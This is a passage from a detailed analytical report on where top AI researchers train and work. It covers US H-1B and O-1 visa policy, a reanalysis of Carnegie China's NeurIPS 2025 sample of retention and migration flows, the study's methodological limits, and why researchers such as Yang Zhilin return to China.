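| University hires a new doctor already in the United States | No, if USCIS approves the change of status | No |
| Company hires a researcher from abroad | Yes | Yes |
| University hires a researcher from abroad | Yes | No |

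The proposed fee is the larger threat to the Chinese graduates in the Carnegie sample, many of whom took American doctorates, because Trump's payment exempted people already in the country on student visas. Reuters says such people make up a large share of new H-1B workers. The proposed fee would be added to all existing charges. If the government also won its appeal, a company would owe $203,265 to hire one person from abroad.

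The fee could also make it more expensive to move from a university to a company. A professor whose H-1B is exempt from the cap normally needs a place under the cap to take a full-time company job, so her new employer would have to enter the lottery and, if selected, would presumably pay the fee. Many of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved from a university to a company between 2019 and 2025, though some surely had green cards by then.

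The department published a proposal and invited comments, which avoided one of the faults Sorokin found in the earlier policy. It also relies on its power to set immigration fees rather than on the president's power to restrict entry. Opponents can still argue that a charge this far above the cost of processing a petition is a tax, especially when much of the money would go to other parts of the immigration system. The department answers that the law lets it recover those wider costs too.

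The proposal has no force until the department issues a final rule. The department accepted comments until 24 September 2026, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2026).

Universities escaped the proposed fee, but some face state restrictions. In January 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott barred the state's public universities from sponsoring H-1B workers without written permission from the Texas Workforce Commission. He also ordered them to report how many such workers they employed, where those workers came from, and what they had done to find Texans for the jobs.

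### Extraordinary ability and the green card

Our graduate may be able to avoid the H-1B by getting an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability". The O-1 has no annual cap or lottery, and neither of the large fees applies, since both are only for H-1B petitions. A scientist can qualify by meeting at least three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work and making major contributions to the field. In 2022 USCIS published guidance on how people in science and technology could meet these criteria.

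A researcher who has published papers at NeurIPS and reviews for conferences already has part of the evidence she needs. She must still persuade an official that she is near the top of her field, which is easier for an established scientist than for someone who recently finished a doctorate. The people in the Carnegie sample are therefore better placed than most foreign graduates to avoid the H-1B system, but a student who played a minor part in one paper could not count on doing so.

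An O-1 or H-1B visa lets a researcher stay for a limited time. She can apply for a green card through an employer or, if her record is strong enough, on her own. The law limits the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country. Because so many people born in China apply, they have often waited years longer than applicants born in most other places. A researcher who was born in Shanghai and grew up in Canada waits in the Chinese queue, although the Carnegie study would count her as Canadian if she took her first degree in Canada.

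On the day he announced the $100,000 payment, Trump created a "Gold Card", which offers a faster route to residence in return for a $1 million gift to the government, or $2 million if a company pays. Few new graduates could afford the card, but a company competing for a leading AI researcher could.

Green card holders are exempt from Proclamation 10043, even if they have the kind of background it targets.

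### Effects on the numbers

The Institute of International Education's yearly count of foreign students at American universities included about 372,000 from China in 2019–20 and about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of more than a quarter. These figures cover every subject and level, including graduates on OPT, so they are weak evidence of how many people started doctorates in machine learning. The fall had several causes, including pandemic measures: American consulates in China stopped routine visa services for more than a year, and both governments restricted travel.

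The changes in 2025 appeared earlier in visa figures. The State Department issued about 313,000 student visas in August 2025, 19% fewer than in August 2024. Visas for Indian students fell by about 45%, while those for Chinese students fell much less. The figures therefore do not show that the announcements aimed at China drove away especially large numbers of Chinese applicants. They, too, cover all subjects.

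Most of the evidence on H-1B workers covers the technology industry in general. TRAC, a research group that analyses government records, predicted in February 2026 that the payment and the weighted lottery would reduce participation and change which jobs and places received workers. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and some other large users of the visa were moving to expand in India after changes to how the government screens and processes applicants. Neither report separates AI researchers from the much larger number of programmers and other staff who use the visa.

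The figures specific to AI are older. The share of Chinese graduates at US institutions fell between 2019 and 2022. Proclamation 10043 could have contributed, because a student refused a visa in the summer of 2020 might otherwise have been publishing from an American laboratory by the end of 2022. But the pandemic also disrupted travel over this period, and China was training many more researchers who found work at home. The samples do not show whether, or how much, each of these factors contributed to the fall.

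The H-1B payment cannot explain any of that decline. It could hardly have affected the 2025 sample either, because researchers submitted those papers months before Trump announced the payment.

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is still the best AI-specific evidence on whether researchers stay, but it provides little evidence about the new rules. Neither Proclamation 10043 nor the new fees would have applied to any of the 100 who already had green cards. A student who began a doctorate in 2021 would normally finish in 2026 or 2027 and look for her first full-time job under different rules.

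## September 2026: where researchers who change country now work

Of the 10,280 researchers in Carnegie China's 2025 sample, between 3,000 and 4,200 worked outside the country where they took their first degree. At least 55% of these mobile researchers were in the United States, and the true share is probably higher, though no more than about 76%. These limits come from arithmetic on the study's counts, not from Ma and Yang themselves. The Korean news agency Yonhap set out the counts in detail in Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

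### Counts, flows and retention rates

China employed 4,174 of the researchers (40.6%) and the United States 3,514 (34.2%). Europe employed 706 (6.9%), South Korea 487 (4.7%), Britain 312 (3.0%) and Singapore 271 (2.6%). The remaining 816 worked elsewhere. These counts treat Europe as a single place and list Britain separately.

| | China | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
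| Took first degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 | about 660 | about 585 |
| Of these, work there now | 4,056 | 1,214 | about 395 | about 450 |
| Of these, work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 | about 265 | about 135 |
| Came from elsewhere | 118 | 2,300 | about 310 | about 35 |
| All who work there | 4,174 | 3,514 | 706 | 487 |
| Net flow | −1,729 | +2,145 | about +50 | about −100 |
| Retention rate | 68.7% | 88.7% | 60.1% | 77.2% |

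Herald Economy gives inflows and outflows only for China and the United States. For Europe and South Korea, it gives the workforce, the share of first degrees and the retention rate. The other numbers can be calculated from those to within about ten people.

The American figures are consistent with each other. Of the 3,514 people who work in the United States, 2,300 are newcomers, which leaves 1,214 American graduates. Another 155 American graduates work abroad, for a total of 1,369. That total is 13.3% of the sample, which matches the published share of American first degrees. The 1,214 who stayed are 88.7% of the total, which matches the published retention rate. The Chinese figures are consistent in the same way. This confirms that the flows do not count arrivals and departures during 2025.

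Of the 4,174 researchers in China, only 118, or about one in 35, took their first degree elsewhere. The proportion is about one in 14 in South Korea, more than two in five in Europe, and about two in three in the United States. China's lead as a workplace therefore comes almost entirely from people who took their first degree there.

If China's retention rate for its graduates rose to the American rate of 88.7%, China would employ about 5,350 people, more than half of the sample, without attracting any more foreigners.

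The Economist's separate analysis of the same 2025 conference also put the Chinese retention rate at nearly 70%, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The two analyses differ more on the share of researchers China trains. The Economist found that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, while Carnegie found that 57% of its sample had taken their first degree there. "Begun their careers" probably means roughly the same as taking a first degree, since The Economist's figure for 2019 was 29%, the same as MacroPolo's share of first degrees.

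### The American share of everyone who moved

The News International reported that the United States still led in attracting researchers who move to another country. Measuring that lead requires the number of foreign graduates working in every country. Herald Economy reports at most the size of the workforce for Britain, Singapore and the smaller places, which together employed 1,399 people.

The American share would be lowest if none of the 1,399 researchers in the other places, such as Britain and Canada, studied in the country where they work. The sample would then include about 4,160 movers: 2,300 in the United States, 118 in China, 310 in Europe, 35 in South Korea and 1,399 in the other places. The American share would be 55%. It would be 57% without the 155 American graduates who work abroad, who could not have moved to the United States in the study's sense.

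The real figure must be higher, because some British graduates surely work in Britain. If half of the 1,399 had trained where they now work, the American share of all movers would be 66%.

The counts treat Europe as one place, so they record a German graduate who works in Paris as having stayed. This can overstate the United States' share of researchers who change country. But even if all of the roughly 395 European graduates working in Europe had moved from one European country to another, and everyone in Britain, Singapore and the smaller places had also moved, the United States would still have slightly more than half of the total.

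The United States had far more researchers from abroad than any other destination. Europe had about 310 from outside Europe, Britain had at most 312, and Singapore had at most 271, each less than a seventh of the US total.

### Chinese graduates who work abroad

Chinese graduates are the largest group of movers, and the only one for which the reported figures show destinations in both 2022 and 2025.

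| Researchers with a first degree from China | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Work in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Work in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Work elsewhere | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| American share of those outside China | 73% | 68% |

In 2025 about 1,250 of these Chinese graduates worked in the United States, still more than twice as many as the 600 or so in all other countries outside China. But the share working abroad had fallen from 43% to 31% in three years.

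The proportion of Chinese graduates working in the United States fell by 10.6 points, mostly because more of them were in China. That alone would have lowered the proportion by about 9 points, even if those abroad had still favoured America as strongly as in 2022. The other 2 points or so came from a shift towards other foreign countries.

The other countries' share of Chinese graduates fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, so they did not pick up the researchers whom the United States failed to attract. Singapore, Britain and the rest gained on the United States among Chinese researchers abroad, but all of them lost share to China.

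The drop from 73% to 68% is also the less certain of the two changes. The 2022 figure is based on about 630 people working outside China, so the true decline could be anywhere from one to ten percentage points, by the usual formula for random samples. MacroPolo's figures for 2019 suggest that the decline began earlier, since nearly nine in ten of the Chinese graduates working outside Chinese institutions were then at American ones. MacroPolo classified institutions by the location of their headquarters and covered fewer than 200 Chinese graduates, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

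The 600 Chinese graduates in other countries also set an upper limit on the American share of all movers. Europe and South Korea together had only about 345 researchers from elsewhere. Even if all of them were Chinese graduates, another 250 Chinese graduates must have been in Britain, Singapore or the smaller places. That brings the total to at least 3,010 movers, so the 2,300 in the United States make up at most 76%.

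Most movers who studied in neither China nor the United States probably went to the United States too, but the evidence for this group is weaker and does not quite prove it. About 1,050 of them worked in the United States. At worst, if everyone in Britain, Singapore and the smaller places came from abroad, that is 49% of the group's movers. If half of those people had trained locally, it is 72%.

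### Why one share rose while the other fell

Ma and Yang present a 4-point rise in the share of US-based researchers who have a Chinese first degree as evidence that America remains a magnet for Chinese talent. Over the same period, the share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States fell by more than 10 points. Both shares count people who studied in China and work in the United States, but the first divides that number by all US-based researchers and the second by all Chinese graduates.

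Scaling each year's sample to 1,000 researchers makes this easier to see.

| Per 1,000 top researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in China | 463 | 574 |
| Work in the United States | 464 | 342 |
| Studied in China and work in the United States | 147 | 122 |
| As a share of all who studied in China | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| As a share of all who work in the United States | 31.7% | 35.6% |

Chinese graduates working in the United States fell from 147 to 122 of every 1,000 researchers worldwide, a drop of about a sixth. Other researchers in the United States, including Americans, fell from 317 to 220, a drop of almost a third. Chinese graduates became a larger part of the American workforce because their share of the world total fell more slowly.

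The 4-point rise therefore does not mean that the United States became more attractive to Chinese researchers. It could have happened even if no Chinese graduate had moved there after 2022, as long as growth in other countries' research had sufficiently lowered the share of everyone else in America.

News reports have confused the two shares. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, says that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States actually increased". Read literally, that describes the share that fell from 31.8% to 21.2%. The News International reported the change as a 4-point increase in the *number* of Chinese graduates based in America.

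The number of Chinese graduates publishing at the conference from the United States may well have grown, though the 4 points do not measure this. The conference's main track accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of these graduates rose by more than half, even though their share of the total fell. It is a separate question whether all the authors in a group twice as large would still be "top" researchers.

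The rise also depends on which version of the 2022 data one uses. MacroPolo had reported that Chinese graduates made up 38% of the top researchers at US institutions that year, which would make the 35.6% for 2025 a small fall. The decline in the share of Chinese graduates going to America is better supported, because both versions put that share above 30% in 2022.

### The 30 to 1 ratio

Ma and Yang report that in 2025, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States for every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China. In 2022, the ratio was 46 to 1. Since about 1,250 researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States, the 2025 ratio implies that about 42 with American first degrees worked in China.

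Several reports described the figure as a count of people going home. IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, "only one researcher made the reverse move from the United States to China". The Straits Times wrote of one who "made the opposite journey", which is easy to read the same way. But Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, who returned to China after an American doctorate, would be in neither the 30 nor the 1, because he has a Chinese first degree and works in China.

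Among the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, about nine stayed at American institutions for every one who returned to China, and this count leaves out everyone who went home before 2019. Using the 30 to 1 ratio to measure return would therefore greatly underestimate how many Chinese researchers go back.

Under the origin rule, a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and now works in Shanghai counts as an American-origin researcher in China. Some of the 42 are probably people like this, so the ratio may include a few returnees, but only those who left China before college. The number of people who grew up in the United States and moved to China may also be lower than 42.

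Part of the imbalance comes from the difference in group size. The sample has more than four times as many Chinese graduates as American ones, so even if both groups moved to the other country at the same rate, Chinese researchers in America would outnumber American researchers in China by more than four to one. Comparing rates removes this effect. About 21% of Chinese graduates worked in the United States, and about 3% of American graduates worked in China. A Chinese graduate was thus about seven times as likely to work in the other country, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the thirtyfold difference in raw numbers.

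Ma and Yang take the change from 46 to 30 as a sign that the flow has become less one-sided. It may have, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance, because the 2022 ratio rests on very few people. About 464 Chinese graduates in that sample worked in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 means that only about 10 American graduates worked in China. Two more would have made it 39 to 1, and two fewer would have made it 58 to 1.

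Besides the 42 or so American graduates, about 76 researchers had come to China from other countries. The total of 118 is a better measure of China's foreign recruitment than the ratio, and it is small. Europe, with about a sixth as many researchers as China, had more than twice as many who had come from elsewhere.

### Europe, South Korea, Singapore and India

Ma and Yang write that South Korea and Singapore made "notable gains" while Europe "continued to falter". But Europe gained researchers overall through migration, while South Korea lost them.

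South Korea is better at training and keeping researchers than at attracting them. Its share of first degrees rose from 4.8% to 5.7%, and its retention rate of 77.2% is the second highest, after the United States, of the four that Herald Economy reports. But about 135 of its graduates worked abroad, and only about 35 people had come from other countries. In this respect South Korea resembles China on a much smaller scale.

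The study also ranks institutions by the number of sampled authors who work there. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University took first and second place, and KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, came third, up from 15th in 2022. The top ten went from eight American and two Chinese institutions in 2022 to five Chinese universities, four American institutions and KAIST in 2025.

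Companies also fell in the ranking, with Google dropping from first to seventh and Microsoft and Meta, previously sixth and seventh, leaving the top ten. These companies may still employ as many leading researchers as before, because a company that publishes less falls in such a ranking even if its staff stays the same.

Singapore has only two universities in the ranking, but both rose quickly. The National University of Singapore went from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Singapore employed 271 people in the sample, close to Britain's 312. The ranking counts authors by where they work, so it does not show how many of them Singapore trained and how many it recruited. Some of the 600 Chinese graduates who worked outside both China and the United States probably worked there.

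Europe's retention rate of 60.1% is the lowest of the four, and the rate for a typical European country may be even lower, because moves within Europe are not counted as departures. Europe's share of first degrees fell from 7.2% to 6.4%, and ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the top institutions. Yet Ma and Yang found that Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work. Consistent with this, about 265 European graduates had left and about 310 researchers had come from elsewhere, for a net gain of roughly 50.

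That small surplus assumes that every count defines Europe the same way. If the European share of first degrees included Britain but the workforce figure did not, the true gain would be larger, because Britain's 312 researchers would have to be added to the European workforce. Either way, Europe did not have a net loss. Many researchers left, but slightly more arrived.

India was a major source of researchers for American laboratories in the earlier editions. Its share of first degrees fell from 6.2% in 2022 to 4.0% in 2025, and the share of Indian talent working in the United States also fell. No Indian institution made the ranking in either year. About 410 people in the 2025 sample had studied in India, but the country was not among the six largest workplaces, so it must have employed fewer than 271. Its net loss was at least about 140, more than South Korea's from a smaller group of graduates.

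If the number of authors at the conference doubled along with the number of accepted papers, the number who had studied in India rose by more than a quarter, even though India's share fell. On the same assumption, the number who had studied in China grew to about two and a half times its 2022 level.

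## What the 2025 sample can and cannot show

The Carnegie Endowment study covers 40% of the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its findings about who stays and who moves hold for the whole conference only if the other 60%, about 15,400 people, had similar careers.

### How Ma and Yang chose the 10,280

NeurIPS takes submissions through OpenReview, a website where authors enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang took their data from there, as Stan explains, and traced the authors whose histories ran from a first degree to a current employer. AI coding tools helped them process the records, and people checked the results.

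MacroPolo did the reverse for 2019, drawing papers at random and then looking up all their authors. The 2022 edition also used a random sample, of about 3,150 people, judging from Carnegie's figures for that year.

If the 10,280 people were a random sample, the margin of error for a share like the American 34% would be less than one percentage point. But the sample includes only people who filled in their profiles, and a larger sample would not correct for any difference between them and those who did not.

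China employs 660 more people in the sample than the United States does. The United States would still be the largest workplace overall if its share of the 15,400 missing authors were a little over four percentage points higher than China's. Ma and Yang did not publish this calculation.

The result about mobile researchers is much harder to overturn. The United States has 2,300 researchers from elsewhere, and no other country can have more than 312. Another country would match the United States only if it had attracted about 2,000 more of the missing authors than the United States did.

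### Who is missing

The Economist's own study of the 2025 conference offers a good check. The magazine applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It also counted lead authors by country, and these counts total 5,763, nearly one for every accepted paper.

| | Carnegie, 10,280 authors | The Economist, almost 4,000 authors | The Economist, 5,763 lead authors |
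|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 41% | 37% | 37% (2,152) |
| Work in the United States | 34% | 32% | 31% (1,810) |
| Work elsewhere | 25% | 31% | 31% (1,801) |
| First degree from China | 57% | about 50% | not counted |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% | not counted |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 69% | 68% | not counted |

About 119 people work in China for every 100 who work in the United States, both in the Carnegie sample and among the lead authors. So leaving out incomplete profiles probably did not create China's lead.

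The 2025 sample may underrepresent researchers in other countries, particularly in Europe. Continental Europe accounts for 6.9% of the Carnegie sample but about 12% of the lead authors. Part of the difference could come from how each count defines Europe, or from European papers having fewer co-authors. But if European researchers were less likely to complete their profiles, the study makes Europe look weaker than it is.

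This would also overstate the share of researchers who move to the United States. Raising the numbers for the rest of the world to match the lead-author count lowers the minimum American share of mobile researchers from 55% to about 48%, and the more realistic estimate from 66% to about 60%. The United States would still be far ahead of any other destination. Even if Europe had twice as many newcomers as in the Carnegie sample, its total would be only slightly more than a quarter of the American one.

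Incomplete profiles may also make the sample too young. A doctoral student's first degree is recent and fills much of a short CV, while a senior professor has less reason to list one from 1985. Because China's share of first degrees has grown so quickly, a sample that is too young would overstate that share. The Economist's lower figure for Chinese first degrees is consistent with this, although its American figure is slightly lower too.

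The change of method makes comparisons with earlier years less certain than the 2025 figures. In its study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo dropped some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they earned their first degrees. This tends to understate China's share of the workforce. If the same problem affected the 2019 and 2022 editions, and OpenReview profiles reduced it, then part of the measured rise in China's share comes from better records.

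The switch from sampling papers to sampling people also gives less weight to prolific authors, who tend to be senior. A laboratory head with ten accepted papers is about ten times as likely to appear in a small random sample of papers as a student with one, but the 2025 Carnegie sample counts each of them once if their profile is complete. The switch cannot explain why China overtook the United States, because The Economist still sampled papers and also found China ahead. But it could account for a change of a few points, such as the fall from 73% to 68% in the American share of Chinese graduates working abroad.

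A smaller difference is that 533 of the 5,823 papers come from outside the conference's main track. One of the other tracks, new in 2025, is for position papers on AI's wider effects on society. Even if the earlier editions counted only main-track papers, the 533 make up only 9% of the 2025 total.

### Where a career is recorded

In its study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo counted institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese. If Ma and Yang did the same, a Tsinghua graduate who took a doctorate and then a job in Hong Kong would count as having stayed in China. That would raise China's retention rate and shrink the mobile group, though readers who regard Hong Kong as part of China wouldn't consider this an error. The Economist's list of countries also has no separate entry for Hong Kong.

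*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which collected the affiliations on every accepted paper from the 2025 conference, found that many leading authors also combine a university post with a position at a large AI laboratory. Kaiming He, for example, is a professor at MIT and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网. Counting one post rather than the other could change an institution's rank considerably, but it matters much less for country totals as long as both posts are in the same country.

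Mistakes in reading the profiles would matter most for the smallest groups. If the software assigned the wrong first-degree country to 1% of the 4,056 Chinese graduates working in China, it would create about 40 false newcomers, equal to about a third of the 118 people the study counts as having come to China from elsewhere. The same error rate among the 1,214 American graduates working in the United States would add only about 12 people to the 2,300 newcomers there. The human checks should have caught some of these mistakes, but the count of newcomers to China is still less certain than the count for the United States.

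### One conference and the companies that publish little

The Economist gives two reasons why NeurIPS might make China look stronger than it is. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so they may try harder to present there. And many Chinese AI developers release their models openly, which may encourage their staff to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories.

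A researcher who took a first degree in Delhi and now trains unpublished models in San Francisco is missing from both the 34% of the sample who work in the United States and the 2,300 who came from elsewhere. Leaving out such researchers understates the United States' strength as a workplace and as a destination.

A fairly small number of researchers who publish nothing at NeurIPS could change which country employs the most. The sample covers 40% of the authors, so China's lead of 660 corresponds to about 1,650 people at the whole conference. If American companies employed 1,650 unpublished researchers of the same calibre as the authors, and Chinese companies employed none, the two countries would be level. Nobody has counted these researchers, and Chinese companies surely employ some too.

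The conference also accepts about four times as many papers as it did in 2019. It still accepts only about a quarter of submissions, but they come from a much larger field, so the accepted group may be less exclusive. A narrower definition of "top" could give a different ranking. About a quarter of all authors at the 2018 conference were Chinese-born, but only 10 of the 113 authors whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation were. MacroPolo found that all ten were at American institutions or about to join one.

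In 2022 the United States was still far ahead among the top 2% of researchers. Ma and Yang's key findings include no equivalent figure for 2025, so China's lead among all NeurIPS authors may not extend to this smaller group. In 2019 MacroPolo recommended that future studies also cover citations, other conferences and machine-learning contests, but the series still relied on one conference in 2026.

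### Doctoral students count as workers

"Employs" is a loose word for what the study measures, because the count probably includes doctoral students. MacroPolo's 2020 analysis estimated that if the United States cancelled the visas of all the international students in the first edition's sample, the country would lose more than 60% of its top AI students and nearly 20% of all its top AI researchers. If both figures are right, students made up a little under a third of the American total.

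If the same proportions held in 2025, about 700 of the 2,300 researchers who had come to the United States from elsewhere were still students, and about 1,600 had finished their studies and were working there. Those 1,600 are still five times as many as all the researchers in the sample who worked in Britain, including British researchers, so the American lead among mobile researchers does not depend on counting students.

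China's lead as a workplace might disappear if students were excluded. Digital Science, a research data company, finds that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West, according to The Economist. Applying those proportions to the Carnegie sample leaves about 2,200 non-students in China and 2,500 in the United States. The estimate is rough because Digital Science covers a much wider group of researchers. But it suggests that China may have overtaken the United States in the number of people doing top research, but not yet in the number employed to do it.

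Counting students also makes the American figure depend on graduate admissions. If American universities admitted fewer foreign doctoral students, the country's share would fall even if every laboratory kept all its staff. A company could lose a new employee over a work visa and the figure might not change, because that person was already counted as working in the United States throughout the doctorate.

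### The delay

Researchers submitted their papers for the 2025 conference in the spring of that year, and many had chosen their country long before. MacroPolo similarly warned in 2019 that its data might be a "lagging indicator" of the effects of American visa restrictions.

The 2025 sample can reflect the 2020 order against some Chinese graduate students, which had been in force for five years, but it can barely reflect the visa measures of 2025 and 2026. For example, a student who went to Singapore in autumn 2025 instead of starting an American doctorate could not have appeared in the sample as a newcomer to either country.

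Even a severe drop in arrivals would take time to show in the sample. If a tenth of the 2,300 newcomers in the United States had arrived in the previous year and arrivals then halved, after one year the country would have about 115 fewer researchers than otherwise. Its share of the sample would fall from 34% to 33%, and it would still be by far the largest destination in the data.

The sample also contains many people who have not yet decided where to settle. *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website, uses OpenReview histories to group researchers by the year they probably finished their doctorates. It lists 16 people for 2000, 164 for 2015 and 1,480 for 2025. Among those who studied abroad, many in the older groups have returned to China, while many in the younger ones are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs. A count taken now does not distinguish a student who will return to Shanghai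 in 2029 from one who will stay in California for life, so it may overstate how well the United States retains researchers.

The Economist found that returning to China has become more common. Among Chinese graduates at NeurIPS who had taken a graduate degree abroad, 12% were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found that researchers already established in America mostly stayed, with only 10 of 100 leaving American institutions for Chinese ones in those six years. These findings are compatible because they cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang's group contained only people who were at US institutions in 2019, while The Economist's figure also covers those who studied in other countries, those who had gone home earlier and those who finished their degrees later.

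### Counts of other groups

In the broadest of the other counts, Digital Science finds about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 in the Carnegie sample. China has more active researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, though fewer per head than the West.

The comparison suggests that China's advantage shrinks as the standard for inclusion rises. It does not weaken the claim that the United States is the first choice of researchers who move, because the total does not show where the 51,000 came from. All of them could be people who never left China.

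The Economist's lead-author count supports Carnegie's finding that China is now the largest workplace, but it too lacks data on where lead authors took their first degrees. The newspaper does support the claim about the United States in its broader conclusion that the country still draws more international talent than anywhere else.

A sample of people chosen for where they ended up can make China look like the leading destination. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, studied contributors to the research of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. That is to be expected of people who contributed to a Chinese company's research, and it cannot show where AI researchers in general prefer to go. The study does show that a group too small to affect the national totals can matter a great deal. The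 80 contributors who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most accomplished in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 finds China ahead in AI publications and patents, as Fortune (2026) reports. These measure output, and a country can lead in both without attracting anyone from abroad. Yearly arrivals of researchers would be a better test of whether the United States is losing its appeal. One would also need the figures for competing countries, because US arrivals could fall steeply and still be the highest of any country.

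Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) provides more recent data on movement, covering the wider AI workforce between April 2024 and September 2025. It suggests that changes to American policy, especially on visas, may be pushing both Americans and foreigners towards other countries. Because it follows recent moves, it could detect a change years before the NeurIPS samples do. But the AI workforce includes many people who would never publish at NeurIPS, and the data end in the month Trump announced the $100,000 payment for H-1B workers.

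## 2024 to 2026: why movers choose the United States and what draws them elsewhere

None of the main studies of AI researchers' careers asked the researchers why they moved. Ma and Yang used career profiles, Sheehan and Zhuang used public web pages, and a team at Stanford's Hoover Institution used publication records. These sources show where people went and roughly when. Their reasons have to be inferred from comparisons between groups, the timing of the moves, and the few accounts of individual researchers' choices.

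### The doctorate as the way in

Many researchers first come to the United States for a degree rather than a job. International students earn more than half of the country's AI-related master's degrees, according to *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026).

Most Chinese nationals who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States, though the share has fallen. More than nine in ten of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. For more recent graduates, the rate was about 83% as of 2023, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy. These figures cover all of science and engineering rather than AI alone, and the later one predates the visa measures of 2025.

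A US doctorate gives a foreign student five or six years to do internships, publish with established researchers and meet employers. By the time she chooses a country, many of her professional contacts are American. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls America's success in attracting strong students and researchers a "capture effect". He argues that US policymakers worry too much about having trained China's talent and too little about how much the United States has gained from it.

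The high stay rate partly reflects plans that students made before they arrived, since a student who hopes to live in California has more reason to choose Stanford than one who hopes to live in Shanghai.

China now keeps about as large a share of its doctoral graduates as the United States does. *China AI Atlas* finds that 79% of the AI researchers who took doctorates in China work there now. The American and Chinese rates cover different groups, so the four-point gap between them means little. But they suggest that roughly four in five Chinese researchers who took a doctorate in either country end up working there.

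### Money, computing power and laboratories

American companies and investors have far more money to spend on researchers. Private AI investment in 2025 was $258.9 billion in the United States, about 21 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Futurism. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funding.

Much of the money goes on computing power. Researchers test new ideas for training models by running experiments, and the largest experiments need thousands of specialised chips. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a researcher may be able to test more ideas in San Francisco than in Beijing.

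The United States also produces more leading models than China. Fortune reports that the AI Index counted 50 from American developers and 30 from Chinese ones. But the gap in quality has narrowed. On Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by 39 in March 2026.

By 2025 China offered many chances to do the best AI research, so a researcher who wants to work on advanced models has less need to leave. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years earlier, China offered so few that anyone who wanted to do such research had to go to America.

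Established networks are harder to measure than chips or investment. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes Li, a scholar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders because they have the contacts and resources to do it. Students, mid-career engineers and first-time founders may find it harder. Li says "the tacit layer" stops moving, which presumably means the know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down.

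If Li is right, a count of famous researchers would be slow to show the change. Carnegie's sample should show it sooner because it includes students as well as laboratory heads.

Despite these American advantages, the share of Chinese graduates working in the United States fell by a third between 2022 and 2025, even as American companies invested heavily in AI.

### Yang Zhilin's choice

Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, after four years instead of the usual six or so. He had already interned at Google and Meta. He went back to China, although Apple wanted to hire him and he could have done postdoctoral research at Stanford or MIT, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026).

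Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who supervised Yang's doctorate, recalled that Yang wanted to try starting a company and thought he would regret it for life if he didn't. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which The Straits Times describes as ranking alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

His case doesn't fit either half of the usual explanation well. He had good American offers, and he left before Proclamation 10043, before the pandemic and long before the new H-1B charges. He also can't have gone home for a job at DeepSeek or Moonshot, because neither company existed yet. The chance to build his own company in China seems to have drawn him, rather than a well-paid job at someone else's.

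That account rests on one supervisor's memory, and Yang's case is unusual. *China AI Atlas* finds that researchers who return from abroad typically do so seven to ten years after finishing their doctorates, while Yang returned almost at once. If that pattern holds, the people going home in 2026 mostly graduated between 2016 and 2019, when American doctoral programmes were taking in far fewer future AI researchers than they did later. Returns could therefore rise for years even if neither country's appeal changes.

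### Pay, shares and recruiters in China

A Chinese graduate finishing a doctorate today can choose from employers that were not available to Yang. Ma told reporters that there was both a push from America and a pull from China, according to The News International. He described the industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "formidable" and its pay as "pretty comparable".

Some of that pay comes as share grants, which makes offers hard to compare. Employees can turn shares in a private company into cash only if the company lists on a stock market, another company buys it, or investors buy shares from the staff. The Chinese government can affect all three. According to AI Directory, Bloomberg has reported that Beijing may require some leading AI companies, including Moonshot, to get approval before they take American money. A rule like that would reduce the number of investors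 who could fund Moonshot or buy its employees' shares.

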